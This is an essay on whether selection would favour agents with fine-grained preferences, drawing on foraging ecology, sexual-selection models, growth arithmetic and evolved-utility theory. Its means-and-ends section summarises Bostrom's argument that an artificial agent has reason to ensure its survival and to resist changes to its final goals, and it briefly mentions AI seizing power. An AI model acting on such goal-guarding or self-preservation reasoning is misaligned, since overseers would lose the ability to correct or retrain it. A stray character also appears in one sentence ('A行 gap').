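# Would selection favour agents with very fine-grained preferences?

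## What fine-grained preferences are, and how selection acts on them

An agent has a fine-grained preference when small differences between outcomes make a large difference to how much the agent values them. Examples include a stamp collector who would pay a fortune for a misprint but nothing for the correct version, and a believer who thinks salvation depends on the exact wording of a creed. Most people's preferences are less fine-grained in most matters. Whether that would remain true over the very long run depends partly on selection. Types of agent that grow faster than others come to make up more of the world, so their preferences become more common. Research on this question does not seem to share a single name, but biologists have studied choosy animals and economists have studied which investors survive in a market.

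Consider two agents who control equal resources. One is content with any flourishing society. The other wants one exact kind, with its own laws, music and way of raising children, and regards a society that differs in a few of these respects as hardly better than an empty planet. Which of them will have more heirs in a thousand generations? Heirs here are any successors with the same preferences, whether children, pupils or copies, and a rich heir counts for more than a poor one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how good the future could be, describes a moral outlook much like the first agent's. On this view, called "easygoing liberalism", material abundance and personal freedom are roughly enough for a mostly great future. The essay is about how much value a future holds if such a view or a fussier one is right, not about how common the holders of each view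 become.

The puzzle has no answer as it stands. The two agents might farm, invest and raise children in exactly the same way and differ only in what they would eventually build. The exact agent's fitness, meaning the rate at which its type or the resources it controls grows relative to others, would then be normal. But if its tastes affected everything it did, it would turn down good land, partners and trades because each was slightly wrong, and its fitness would be poor.

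### Resolution, specificity and complexity

Part of the trouble is that "fine-grained" can mean three things, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

Resolution is the number of differences between outcomes that an agent can register and act on. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, a philosophical paper on why animals evolved preferences, treats a preference as an inner state that represents the expected value of an action the animal can take or of a situation it can tell apart from others. On this account, if nothing in an animal responds to a difference, the animal cannot have a preference that depends on it. Spurrett gives the example of cuckoos, which lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers that can closely resemble the warblers' own. The difference between the eggs matters greatly to the warbler's reproduction but is hard to see. A warbler can make up for poor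 eyesight with other evidence, for instance by rejecting an egg that appears before it has laid any itself, or when it has recently seen cuckoos nearby. Resolution can also vary within a single agent. Spurrett imagines a creature that has detailed preferences about food but switches between feeding and other activities without consulting any preference.

An agent's preferences are more specific the smaller the share of possible outcomes it counts as close to the best. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the example of a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% similar to a friend. Of the ten billion possible ten-digit strings, only one has value for this caller. Measuring specificity in richer cases requires deciding whether to count outcomes equally or by how likely they are, and where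 "close to the best" begins. Moorhouse and MacAskill set that threshold for futures at 90% of the value of the best feasible one. With a 50% threshold, the same agent would look less specific.

A tea taster who can distinguish two hundred teas and enjoys nearly all of them has high resolution and low specificity. Someone who drinks only one brand of cola and cannot tell the others apart has low resolution and high specificity. This preference only requires them to distinguish their brand from the rest.

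The complexity of a preference is the length of its full description. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, a simple goal that a programmer could write down briefly. It contrasts this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The article argues that no page of code could capture the list, because the items do not reduce to one another and most of them need long definitions of their own. It concedes that nobody can establish this for certain without first settling what makes claims about value true.

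The same article also makes a claim it calls fragility. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI receives only 950 of them. If the missing bytes contain the requirement that somebody conscious be there to enjoy it, the result might have 0% of the value rather than 95%. These byte counts are illustrative, not measured. Fragility is a claim about specificity, and it does not follow from complexity. An agent that would be delighted by a world rich in any one item on Frankena's list is easy to please, even though its preference takes pages to describe. An agent that needs every item at once has a preference of about the same length but is very hard to please. The diamond maximiser's goal fits on one line, yet nearly every future anyone would expect gives it almost nothing compared with the most it could have had.

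These distinctions matter for selection because each property requires different resources. Resolution requires sense organs, nervous tissue and time. Spurrett points out that animals should represent the value of their options completely and consistently if only efficient choice mattered, but that none do, because producing and processing such representations takes resources. Complexity takes up memory and processing, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, notes that a very unintelligent system might therefore be unable to hold very complex motivations. He adds that an agent would do well to simplify its own goals when storing part of them takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that the part will ever affect a decision. These demands matter most for small minds with little spare memory.

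A preference can be very specific without requiring keen senses or a long description. The typical disadvantage of a specific preference is that it leads an agent to turn down opportunities, but whether this happens depends on which of the agent's choices the preference governs.

### Means, ends and the proceeds of growth

An agent has a final preference for something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental preference for something it wants only because it leads to something else. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will often share instrumental ones. An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever, still has a reason to survive, because it can then work towards its goal later. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it would stop pursuing its present goals if it came to have others.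 Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, the planning skill that helps an agent to grow does not by itself make its final preferences more or less fine-grained.

So the two agents of the opening example could behave identically for a very long time. Both want to survive and to command more resources, and the exact one can copy whatever growth strategy serves its rivals best while keeping its own final preferences. This is called strategy-stealing. It therefore matters whether an agent's exact preferences are about how to grow or about what to do with the proceeds. Two farmers, for example, might have equally exact tastes. One insists on ploughing with oxen of a particular breed, because he thinks there is no other decent way to farm. The other ploughs with whatever works and spends his profits on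 a chapel in one particular style. The first falls behind every year in which a tractor would have done better, but the second need not fall behind a third farmer who spends the same amount on any pleasant building.

The separation is not always complete, because other people can sometimes see what an agent ultimately wants and may respond to it. Bostrom gives this as one reason an agent might change its own final goals: it may otherwise miss profitable deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. A preference about the distant use of the proceeds could therefore put an agent at a disadvantage today if its neighbours dislike what they expect it to build.

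### The arithmetic of shares

Population geneticists have a simple way to work out what a given cost does over time. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a paper about rival lines of tumour cells, sets out the derivation. Let P and Q be the sizes of two populations that grow exponentially and do not interact, at rates r_P and r_Q. After a time t the first has grown from P(0) to P(0) exp(r_P t), and the second likewise. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

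log(P/Q) = log(P(0)/Q(0)) + (r_P − r_Q) t.

The difference r_P − r_Q is the selection coefficient, and only this difference affects the ratio. The algebra doesn't require the populations to be cells. If an exact taste lowers an agent's growth rate by c, and its rival is otherwise the same, the ratio of the agent's holdings to the rival's is multiplied by exp(−ct) over time t.

Small costs take a long time to show and are then devastating. The table gives the ratio for two agents who start out equal.

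| Cost c, per year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00005 | effectively nil |

If c is 0.1% a year, the ratio of the exact agent's heirs to the easygoing agent's halves about every 690 years. After a thousand human generations of 25 years each, the easygoing agent would have some 70 billion times as many heirs. If c is zero, they would have equally many, and selection would favour neither. If c is below zero, the exact agent would win. This is the case for a warbler if telling eggs apart more precisely raises its reproductive success, by preventing lost broods, more than maintaining that ability lowers it.

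The cost of a taste therefore decides its fate, and the thing to find out about any population, whether of birds, investors or settlers, is where that cost comes from. A little bookkeeping helps. Suppose an agent earns a yearly return ρ on its capital and spends a fraction x of the capital each year on the things it values, so that the capital grows at ρ − x. Then the cost of being exact, relative to a rival, is

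c = (ρ_rival − ρ) + (x − x_rival).

This expression does not depend on what the money buys, so if both agents earn 5% and spend 3%, both grow at 2%. If the exact agent earns only 4.9% because its scruples rule out the best investments, then c is 0.1% and the table applies. Exactness might also change the rate of spending, though it is not obvious in which direction. The agent might spend more because the one kind of society it wants is expensive. But if it can buy only near misses, it may prefer to keep its capital invested and wait, which selection tends to favour.

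Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns against comparing growth rates by dividing one by the other, as many experimenters do, instead of subtracting. The ratio has no direct bearing on how fast shares change. A行 gap of a tenth of a percentage point therefore reduces an agent's share just as fast in an economy that grows at 1% a year as in one that grows at 10%. An agent can lose share while getting richer. If its capital grows at 1.9% a year instead of 2%, after a thousand years it is far wealthier than at the start, but its share has fallen by almost half. Whether it should mind depends on whether faster growers have already taken the things it could buy, such as land.

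A type's share of the population can also look steady while its ratio to a competitor is falling. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, plots a type that starts as one in 100,000 with an advantage of about 1% per generation. The logarithm of its ratio to the rest of the population rises in a straight line from the beginning, but the type takes about 930 generations to reach a tenth of the population and then only about 440 more to reach nine tenths. A population made up almost wholly of exact agents could therefore appear secure for a very long time after an easygoing competitor arrives.

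The formula assumes that the slower type's growth disadvantage stays constant, and Chevin describes two ways in which it may not. First, if the populations share a ceiling on their total numbers, the faster grower's advantage fades to nothing as they approach it. Among agents with tastes, a slower type could then survive indefinitely at whatever share it still held when growth stopped, provided that nobody later took its resources away. Chevin also considers the case where the faster grower has a higher ceiling of its own, and there selection continues at full strength. Second, the disadvantage may depend on how common each type is, as might well be true of exact tastes. Someone who wants an odd thing that few others want may get it cheaply, so the taste would slow growth only a little while it is rare and more as it spreads. Selection would then hold it at an intermediate share.

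A fine-grained preference can disappear even if it doesn't reduce fitness. In a finite population, chance births and deaths change each type's share even when no type has an advantage, and if nothing brings lost types back, only one type will eventually remain.

### Whether competition continues

All of this assumes a competitive future, in which agents who grow more slowly keep losing their share. In a non-competitive future, shares do not depend on fitness, so even a large c does not affect who holds what. Preferences may still change there through value drift, which nobody chooses and selection does not direct.

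*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of what separates these two kinds of future. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Under this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad. The definition excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections or regulated markets.

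Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food per unit of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations, and farmers tended to win fights over land as populations grew. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. He offers this account as "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence, and it should be given no more weight than that.

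The example fits the distinction between ways of growing and uses of the proceeds. Competition over land did not prevent a band that took up farming from keeping its songs and its gods. But if its members valued the foraging life itself, they could not farm and keep that life too. Their preference was about the activity in which they had to compete, so imitating the farmers could not have preserved it.

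Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle stop competitive pressure. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. It would also have to last, because a government that ruled for a million years and then broke up into rival states would have governed for only a small part of the time the Earth has left. The second is strong multilateral coordination, which could stop competitive pressure without a central power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day. They policed the arrangement themselves. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would let each group ignore its competitors because they could not take what it held. Foragers on the Andaman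 Islands had roughly this kind of advantage until ships could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe may protect groups of galaxies in the same way by cutting them off from one another.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the product of three numbers: the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the other two. Assadi gives no figures, but if each chance were one half, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least one in eight, before allowing for human extinction or a seizure of power by AI. The product is a lower bound because a condition may hold and go unused. For example, a world government could halt competition but choose not to.

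The modern world is full of costly tastes that competition has not removed, but Assadi doubts that this will last. Incomes far above subsistence leave people room to indulge values that do nothing for growth, and technology changes too fast for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to displace the others. Both protections will weaken if growth and invention eventually slow down. Selection this weak would also have had little visible effect so far. Over two and a half centuries of industrial life, the ratio for a taste costing 0.1% a year would have fallen only from 1 to about 0.78, which nobody would notice among the other upheavals of the period.

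Competition can change what the dominant actors value, by replacing them or altering their values, and Assadi points out that halting competition later would not undo this. Whoever then gained the power to choose the future would choose it with the preferences that competition had left them.

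## Animals choosing food and mates

Animals make a good first test because natural selection shaped their tastes, and biologists can often measure the disadvantages of those tastes. An animal's taste in food directly affects how fast it can grow and breed, but a female bird's taste for long tails may do nothing for her own survival, and may matter only because it determines which males become fathers.

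### When a forager should be choosy

Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka proposed in 1966 that an animal's best diet depends on how long it must search for each meal. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later explained that an animal should pass over a poor item only if it has a good chance of meeting a better one in the time it would take to catch and eat the poor one. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, modelled this choice for a predator that meets its prey at random.

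Suppose there are two foods. An item of food i gives energy e_i and takes time h_i to handle, and the animal cannot search while it is handling something. During search it meets λ_i items of food i per unit of time. A textbook chapter, also called *Optimal Foraging*, derives the rest by counting. An animal that searches for time S and eats only the better food gains Sλ1e1, and the whole business takes S + Sλ1h1. Its rate of gain is therefore

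R1 = λ1e1/(1 + λ1h1).

If it eats both foods, its rate is

R12 = (λ1e1 + λ2e2)/(1 + λ1h1 + λ2h2).

R12 is a weighted average of R1 and e2/h2, the energy that the poorer food gives per unit of handling time. Adding the poorer food can only raise the average if e2/h2 is above R1. The animal should therefore ignore the poorer food when

e2/h2 < λ1e1/(1 + λ1h1).

The abundance of the poorer food, λ2, does not appear in this condition, so an animal that does best to ignore a poor food should go on ignoring it however common it becomes. The model also predicts that the animal takes either every item of a given food that it meets or none.

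In this example, the better food has e1 = 10 and h1 = 2, so it gives 5 units of energy per unit of handling time. The poorer food has e2 = 3 and h2 = 1, so it gives 3. Setting 10λ1/(1 + 2λ1) equal to 3 gives λ1 = 0.75, so being choosy gives the animal more energy only when it meets the better food more than 0.75 times per unit of time. The table assumes the animal meets the poorer food once per unit of time.

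| Meetings with the better food (λ1) | Rate if it eats only the better food | Rate if it eats both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 4.76 | 4.68 |

Selection therefore favours broad tastes when the better food is scarce and narrow tastes when it is plentiful. In this example, a choosy animal in the leanest conditions loses more than half of what it could have had, while an indiscriminate one in good conditions loses about 4%. The indiscriminate animal would lose 17% if it met the better food twice per unit of time and the poorer food ten times, because it would spend so much of its day handling poor food.

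Werner (1972), in *On the Breadth of Diet in Fishes*, argues that energy gain and fitness usually go together, because an animal that feeds efficiently spends less time exposed to enemies, grows faster and has more energy left for breeding. In pond experiments he ran with colleagues at Cornell, identical starting populations of fish gained between 371% and 932% in dry weight over a season, depending on the nutrients the ponds received. The total quantity of small animals in a pond did not predict this growth, but the quantity of larger ones did. Werner also warns that a fish may have to feed inefficiently to avoid predators, find a mate or defend a territory.

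### What fish and birds do

In 1974, Earl Werner and Donald Hall published an experiment in which they stocked pools with equal numbers of water fleas in each of several sizes and counted how many of each size were eaten by bluegill sunfish, a North American freshwater fish. A bluegill grasps and swallows its prey, so a big water flea takes little more effort to eat than a small one, and it gives more energy. O'Brien, Slade and Vinyard (1976) report the counts in *Apparent Size as the Determinant of Prey Selection by Bluegill Sunfish*. In pools 1.7 metres across, with 50 water fleas of each of three sizes, the fish ate 60 of the middle size (2.5 mm) for every 100 of the largest (3.6 mm). With 75 of each size the figure fell to 42, and with 300 or more it fell to 23.

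So the fish became choosier as food became more plentiful, which the model predicts, but they did not become perfectly choosy. Even in the richest pools they ate about five of the smallest water fleas (1.4 mm) for every 100 of the largest, and the counts show no sudden switch. Individual fish also differed, and three of those in the pools with 75 of each size ate only the largest. A run with 200 of each size broke the trend, as the fish ate 62 middle-sized water fleas for every 100 large ones, but Werner and Hall did that run only once.

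Werner and Hall concluded that the fish were making the best use of their time and energy. O'Brien and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a bluegill chases whatever looks biggest. They let single fish choose between two water fleas at different distances. A 1 mm water flea 7 cm away looks bigger than a 2 mm one 20 cm away. When the difference in apparent height was more than 0.2 degrees, the fish went for the one that looked bigger in 74 of 80 trials. When it was 0.1 degrees or less, they did so in only 61 of 96. A computer simulation of fish that followed this rule reproduced most of the counts from the pools. In a crowded pool, the water flea that looks biggest is nearly always a large one, but in a sparse pool it is often a small one nearby. A fish could therefore adjust its diet sensibly without comparing the energy in different foods, so how choosily an animal behaves can be a poor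 guide to how fine-grained its preferences are.

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, controlled the encounters more tightly. A moving belt carried two kinds of prey made from mealworms, one profitable and one not, past five captive great tits. When both kinds came by rarely, the birds took whatever they met. When the profitable kind came by more often, they ignored the unprofitable kind, even when it became common. This result supported the model, because it isn't obvious that a bird should turn down a food however common it is. But the birds switched gradually rather than in a single step. Krebs and colleagues suggest that they were spending time sampling to find out how common and how profitable each kind was.

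Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) later got less encouraging results in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* They presented the two kinds of prey in random order at four different rates, so that the birds could not predict which would come next. The birds took the more profitable prey in 95% of cases. In 77% of cases, though, the rate at which they attacked the less profitable prey was statistically indistinguishable from 100%.

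Other work has found several reasons why animals fall between the extremes. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, studied great tits hunting hard-to-see prey. A bird that sometimes mistakes one kind for another does best by attacking with a probability between 0 and 1. When the mix of prey changed, the birds adjusted this probability in the right direction, but so slowly that their behaviour suited average conditions over the past several hours and even part of the day before. Cressman, Křivan and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior*, list further explanations that other researchers have proposed, including limits on digestion and a need for nutrients that no single food supplies.

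Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, gives the fullest tally of the early tests. He and Krebs reviewed 125 studies of diet choice and of how long animals stay in a patch of food. Only 11 clearly fitted the models' numerical predictions, although about 64% were not designed to test these. Researchers consistently rejected the all-or-nothing rule, but a hostile reviewer's own count showed that animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75% of the relevant studies. Stephens concludes only that foragers tend to choose options that give more food in less time. He notes that the all-or-nothing rule was always the fragile part of the theory, because it disappears from the model as soon as an animal's choices vary at all.

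Much of what looks like taste in these animals is a response to their circumstances. Hunger, for example, can reverse a preference. Stephens describes experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, a small American songbird. Juncos that were getting enough food preferred a steady supply to a variable one with the same average, but juncos that were losing weight preferred the variable one. A bird that would starve on the average amount needs a chance of getting more, which only the variable supply offers.

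### Rivals of the same species and of other species

Competition affects how choosy animals are by changing what there is to eat. Members of one species mostly rank foods the same way, so a crowd of them uses up the best food first. In the example above, if crowding cuts encounters with the better food from 2 to 0.5 per unit of time, R1 drops from 4 to 2.5. Every animal should then start to accept the poorer food, which gives 3.

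Richard Svanbäck and Daniel Bolnick tested how crowding affects diet in *Intraspecific competition drives increased resource use diversity within a natural population* (2007). They kept three-spined sticklebacks at different densities in enclosures in a natural lake. In the crowded enclosures, prey became scarcer and the fish turned to other kinds. Fish with different body forms turned to different prey, so their diets became less alike. A population can therefore come to eat a much wider range of foods than any one of its members does.

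Other species may have different effects, because they need not want the same things. If a rival species is better at catching an animal's second-best food, the animal's diet loses that food, even though the animal would still eat it if it found any. Werner and Hall's *Niche shifts in sunfishes* (1976) reports a similar effect in three species of sunfish. When each species had a pond to itself, all three fed mostly among the vegetation. When they shared a pond, green sunfish stayed in the vegetation, bluegills took more plankton from the open water, and pumpkinseeds took more prey from the bottom. Over many generations, selection could then favour bodies and tastes suited to the food that remained.

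A rival species that takes the best food, however, has the same effect as crowding. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, a technical report, credits MacArthur with observing that predators should become less selective as prey grows scarce, and that competing species should then overlap more in what they eat. Stephens's distinction between two influences on diet helps explain how both effects can occur. An animal's diet depends on where it looks for food, which determines what it meets, and on which of those things it accepts. Competitors can drive an animal into a small part of its habitat while making it less selective about what it finds there, so a narrow diet is weak evidence of a specific preference.

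### Tastes in mates when choosing is free

The biologist Ronald Fisher explained in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) how a preference could spread without helping any animal survive. Suppose some females prefer males with long tails. Long-tailed males then have more offspring, which tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. Because the two sets of genes are often inherited together, female choice that makes long tails more common also makes the preference more common, which further increases the advantage of long tails. Fisher thought the process might begin because slightly longer tails were useful, and would continue until the tails became a serious handicap.

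Russell Lande gave this idea a mathematical form in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981). A simplified version uses two numbers. Let z be how far the average tail exceeds the length that is best for survival, and let y be the strength of the average female's preference for long tails, with y = 0 meaning that females mate at random. Survival pulls tails back with a force az, and female choice pulls them outward with a force by. Net selection on tails is by − az, and it vanishes when

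z = (b/a)y.

This equation describes a line, and every point on it is an equilibrium. Lande assumes that a female's preference has no effect on her own survival or on how many young she has, so the preference changes only as a result of selection on tails and stops changing when tails do. A population can therefore be at equilibrium whether its females have no preference or insist on enormous tails.

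Whether a population returns to the line after a disturbance depends on how strongly the genes for tail length and preference are associated. Let G be the genetic variance in tail length and B the genetic covariance between tail length and preference. When selection moves the average tail length by one unit, it also moves the average preference by B/G units. If B/G is less than a/b, the population returns to the line, though usually at a different point. If B/G is greater, preference changes too fast for tails to catch up, and the process runs away.

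Free choice thus allows arbitrary preferences to persist, but it does not stop them from changing. Chance changes in gene frequencies can move a population along the line in either direction, since no force pushes it back. Two populations with the same ancestors and the same environment can end up with quite different tastes, which is why Lande thought the process might help new species form.

### What a small cost of choosing does

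In nature, choosing usually has drawbacks. A female who inspects several males before mating loses time, and may meet a predator or miss the best part of the season. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee studied the evolutionary consequences in *The evolution of costly mate preferences* (1991).

In the simplified model, suppose that selection acts directly against preference with a force ky, where k is the cost of choosing. Let H be the genetic variance in preference. In suitable units, the changes per generation are

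Δz = G(by − az) − Bky
Δy = B(by − az) − Hky.

At an equilibrium both must be zero. As long as GH is greater than B², which holds unless the genes for tail and preference are perfectly correlated, this requires by − az = 0 and ky = 0. If k is zero, every point on the line by = az is an equilibrium, so the preference is arbitrary. If k is above zero, however slightly, the only equilibrium is y = 0 and z = 0, where females do not choose. A smaller k only makes the population take longer to reach it.

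Yet peahens do choose, and Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee showed how Fisher's process could still support them. An elaborate ornament depends on many genes working properly, so most mutations that affect it make it smaller. Let this mutation bias shorten the average tail by u each generation, so that the first equation gains a term −u. The equilibrium preference is now

y = uB/[k(GH − B²)].

Mutation keeps producing males with poorer ornaments, so a female always benefits from avoiding them because her sons will be more attractive to other females. At equilibrium, this benefit equals the fitness she loses by choosing. Halving that loss doubles the strength of the preference, and removing the mutation bias eliminates the preference. Females can also benefit from choosing in more ordinary ways, for example if males with long tails are healthier or bring more food to the nest. In all these cases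 the preference persists because it brings a benefit, and without one it would persist only if choosing did not reduce fitness.

### Finches that no longer have to choose

Domestication offers a rough test of what happens to a narrow taste when selection on it weakens. About 250 years ago, Japanese breeders began to keep white-rumped munias, small Asian finches whose domestic descendants are called Bengalese finches. The breeders selected for good parenting, and later for attractive white plumage, but not for any particular way of singing. Wild munias sing their notes in a nearly fixed order, but Bengalese finches now vary the order from one song to the next.

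In *Song learning in wild and domesticated strains of white-rumped munia* (2010), Miki Takahasi and Kazuo Okanoya studied how young males of each strain learn to sing. They had pairs of each strain raise chicks of the other. The wild munias copied munia songs very accurately and Bengalese songs less well, while the domesticated Bengalese finches copied both about equally well. Domestication appears to have weakened an inborn bias towards one kind of song.

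Relaxed selection would explain this. In the wild, selection would have kept the birds' taste narrow, because a munia that responds to the wrong song may waste a breeding season on a bird of another species. A caged bird gets the partner that the breeder gives it, so mutations that loosen the bias can accumulate. Hiroko Kagawa, Okanoya and colleagues (2012) found some support for this explanation among wild munias in Taiwan, where populations that mixed more with a related species had simpler songs.

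There are other explanations, and a single domestication is not enough evidence to distinguish between them. Okanoya's experiments suggest that female Bengalese finches respond more strongly to complex songs, for instance by gathering more nest material. Captivity may have removed the predators and hunger that limited elaborate singing, giving female choice more influence instead of less. Breeders who chose calm birds and good parents may also have changed the birds' stress hormones, which can affect how songbirds develop. And domestic strains usually descend from few founders, so chance may have fixed some of the differences.

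### Agents who plan ahead

The biologists were not writing about agents with long-term aims, so applying their work to such agents is an extrapolation. The rule from the diet model seems the safest part to extend, since it doesn't depend on genes. A settler who spends ten years improving a mediocre valley cannot spend them looking for a better one, and whether to take the valley depends on how common good valleys are. A settler with high standards may grow faster than one who takes the first valley available if good valleys are common, but high standards slow growth if they are rare.

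But the rule concerns ways of growing. A planner can work out that times are hard, lower its standards for land or trading partners, and raise them again later without changing what it ultimately wants. The foraging experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about instrumental preferences but almost none about final ones.

The mate-choice models come closer to final preferences, since a peahen does not want a mate with a long tail as a means to anything she knows about. The way they model the disadvantages of being choosy also applies to any agent whose preferences slow its growth. Fisher's process applies only if something passes both a preference and the preferred trait to the same heirs. Genes do this in birds, and a school that admits pupils for their style and then teaches them to admire it might do this among people. But an agent that simply copies itself does not need to attract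 a partner.

Drift might also affect planners differently. Birds cannot notice or stop the drift of their population's tastes along Lande's line. A planner has a reason to guard its goals against change, as Bostrom argued, so an exact preference that carries no disadvantage could last much longer in its descendants than in a lineage of birds. However, guarding the preference would take resources, which would have to count as a disadvantage of having it.

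## How many differences an evolved sense of value registers

A great tit that cannot quickly tell a good mealworm from a poor one will make mistakes. Sharper senses and a larger brain would prevent some of them, but would also require more food. Since about 2001, economists have modelled this trade-off to explain human tastes, and their models give a rough estimate of how small a difference in value an agent should be able to detect. They treat utility, the number representing how much an agent values an outcome, as a physical signal in the brain that selection can shape.

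### Why tastes attach to food and not only to offspring

Types spread by leaving descendants, so it seems odd that animals care about anything else. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that an agent which fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would do best to want only descendants. If it also liked food for its own sake, it would sometimes eat when it should not.

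In their model, an agent takes or leaves one option, such as a meal guarded by a jealous rival. Its chance of surviving to breed is p if it eats and q if it does not, so it should eat whenever p is greater than q. It has only noisy clues about p and q, and it has to interpret all of them by the same rule, although some kinds of clue deserve more trust than others. Let δ be its estimate of p − q, and let y be the pleasure of eating, on a scale where surviving to breed is worth 1. The agent eats when

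y + δ > 0.

If the agent's estimates were perfect, the best y would be zero. When they are imperfect, some other y almost always works better, because it offsets mistakes the agent would otherwise keep making. For instance, after several good years people may conclude that they can safely turn down a meal, though a famine could still come next year. A liking for food corrects this error in people who know nothing about past famines.

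Selection could in principle correct the beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is much harder. If people who like carrots slightly more have more children, the taste will spread, even if the reason is complicated. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take far more trial and error. They point out that a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what is known about nutrition would run to thousands and probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

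An animal also can't learn what to prefer by watching which habits lead to offspring, because it has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An agent that tries each once, commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will commit to B a third of the time. It then averages 1.56 offspring per generation, against 1.67 for an agent born preferring A. At that rate, the ratio of experimenters to agents born preferring A would halve about every ten generations.

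An inborn taste need not cover everything that helps an animal breed. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, the pleasure attached to an action should reflect only the part of its value that the agent fails to see. An agent that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, doesn't need to enjoy courtship. Selection therefore tends to turn a means into an end when the animal doesn't understand what the means leads to. These ends can also compete with reproduction. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a set of slides from 2012, notes that people have many innate wants and sacrifice offspring for other goods.

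### Sorting outcomes into bins

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an agent with limited powers of discrimination should use them mainly on the choices it is most likely to face. Robson and Robalino compare this to choosing the range on a voltmeter, where the needle hardly moves if the range is too high and sticks at the top if it is too low.

In the basic model, every option has a true value between 0 and 1, measured in fitness. An agent meets two options at a time, drawn independently from a distribution with density f, so f is high at values that come up often. The agent sees only which of N bins each value falls into, and it takes the option in the higher bin. If both fall into the same bin, it picks at random and is wrong half the time.

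Let p_k be the probability that an option falls into bin k. The chance of a mistake is then

½(p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N²).

The probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. An agent therefore makes the fewest mistakes when each of its N bins contains 1/N of the options, and its chance of a mistake is then 1/(2N). With ten bins, it errs once in twenty choices on average. The bins are narrower where options are more common, and the number of bins per unit of value is proportional to f.

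Some mistakes matter more than others, however, and the options in a wide bin can differ a great deal. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, therefore looked for the arrangement that loses the least fitness. Consider a bin of width w, narrow enough that f hardly changes across it. Both options fall into it with probability (fw)². Two random points in an interval of width w are on average w/3 apart, and the agent picks the worse one half the time, so the bin adds f²w³/6 to the expected loss. If there are n bins per unit of value at that point, then w = 1/n, and the total is

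L = (1/6) ∫ f(y)²/n(y)² dy, where ∫ n(y) dy = N.

In the best arrangement, an extra bin saves the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a bin would improve it. That saving is f²/(3n³), so n³ is proportional to f², and n is proportional to f^(2/3).

If one range of values comes up eight times as often as another, an agent should give it eight times as many bins per unit of value to minimise mistakes, but only four times as many to minimise lost fitness. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) derives the losses in the limit of large N. When f = 5y⁴, so that good options are much more common than bad ones, Netzer's arrangement, which minimises lost fitness, loses about half as much fitness as the one that minimises mistakes, and less than a fifth as much as bins of equal width.

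These results assume that the agent perceives each option accurately before sorting it. *Perception, utility, and evolution*, a follow-up to Netzer's paper, drops this assumption. It finds that utility should then rise less steeply over events that are easier to perceive, and that the best utility function may have flat stretches where the agent is indifferent between outcomes that differ in fitness.

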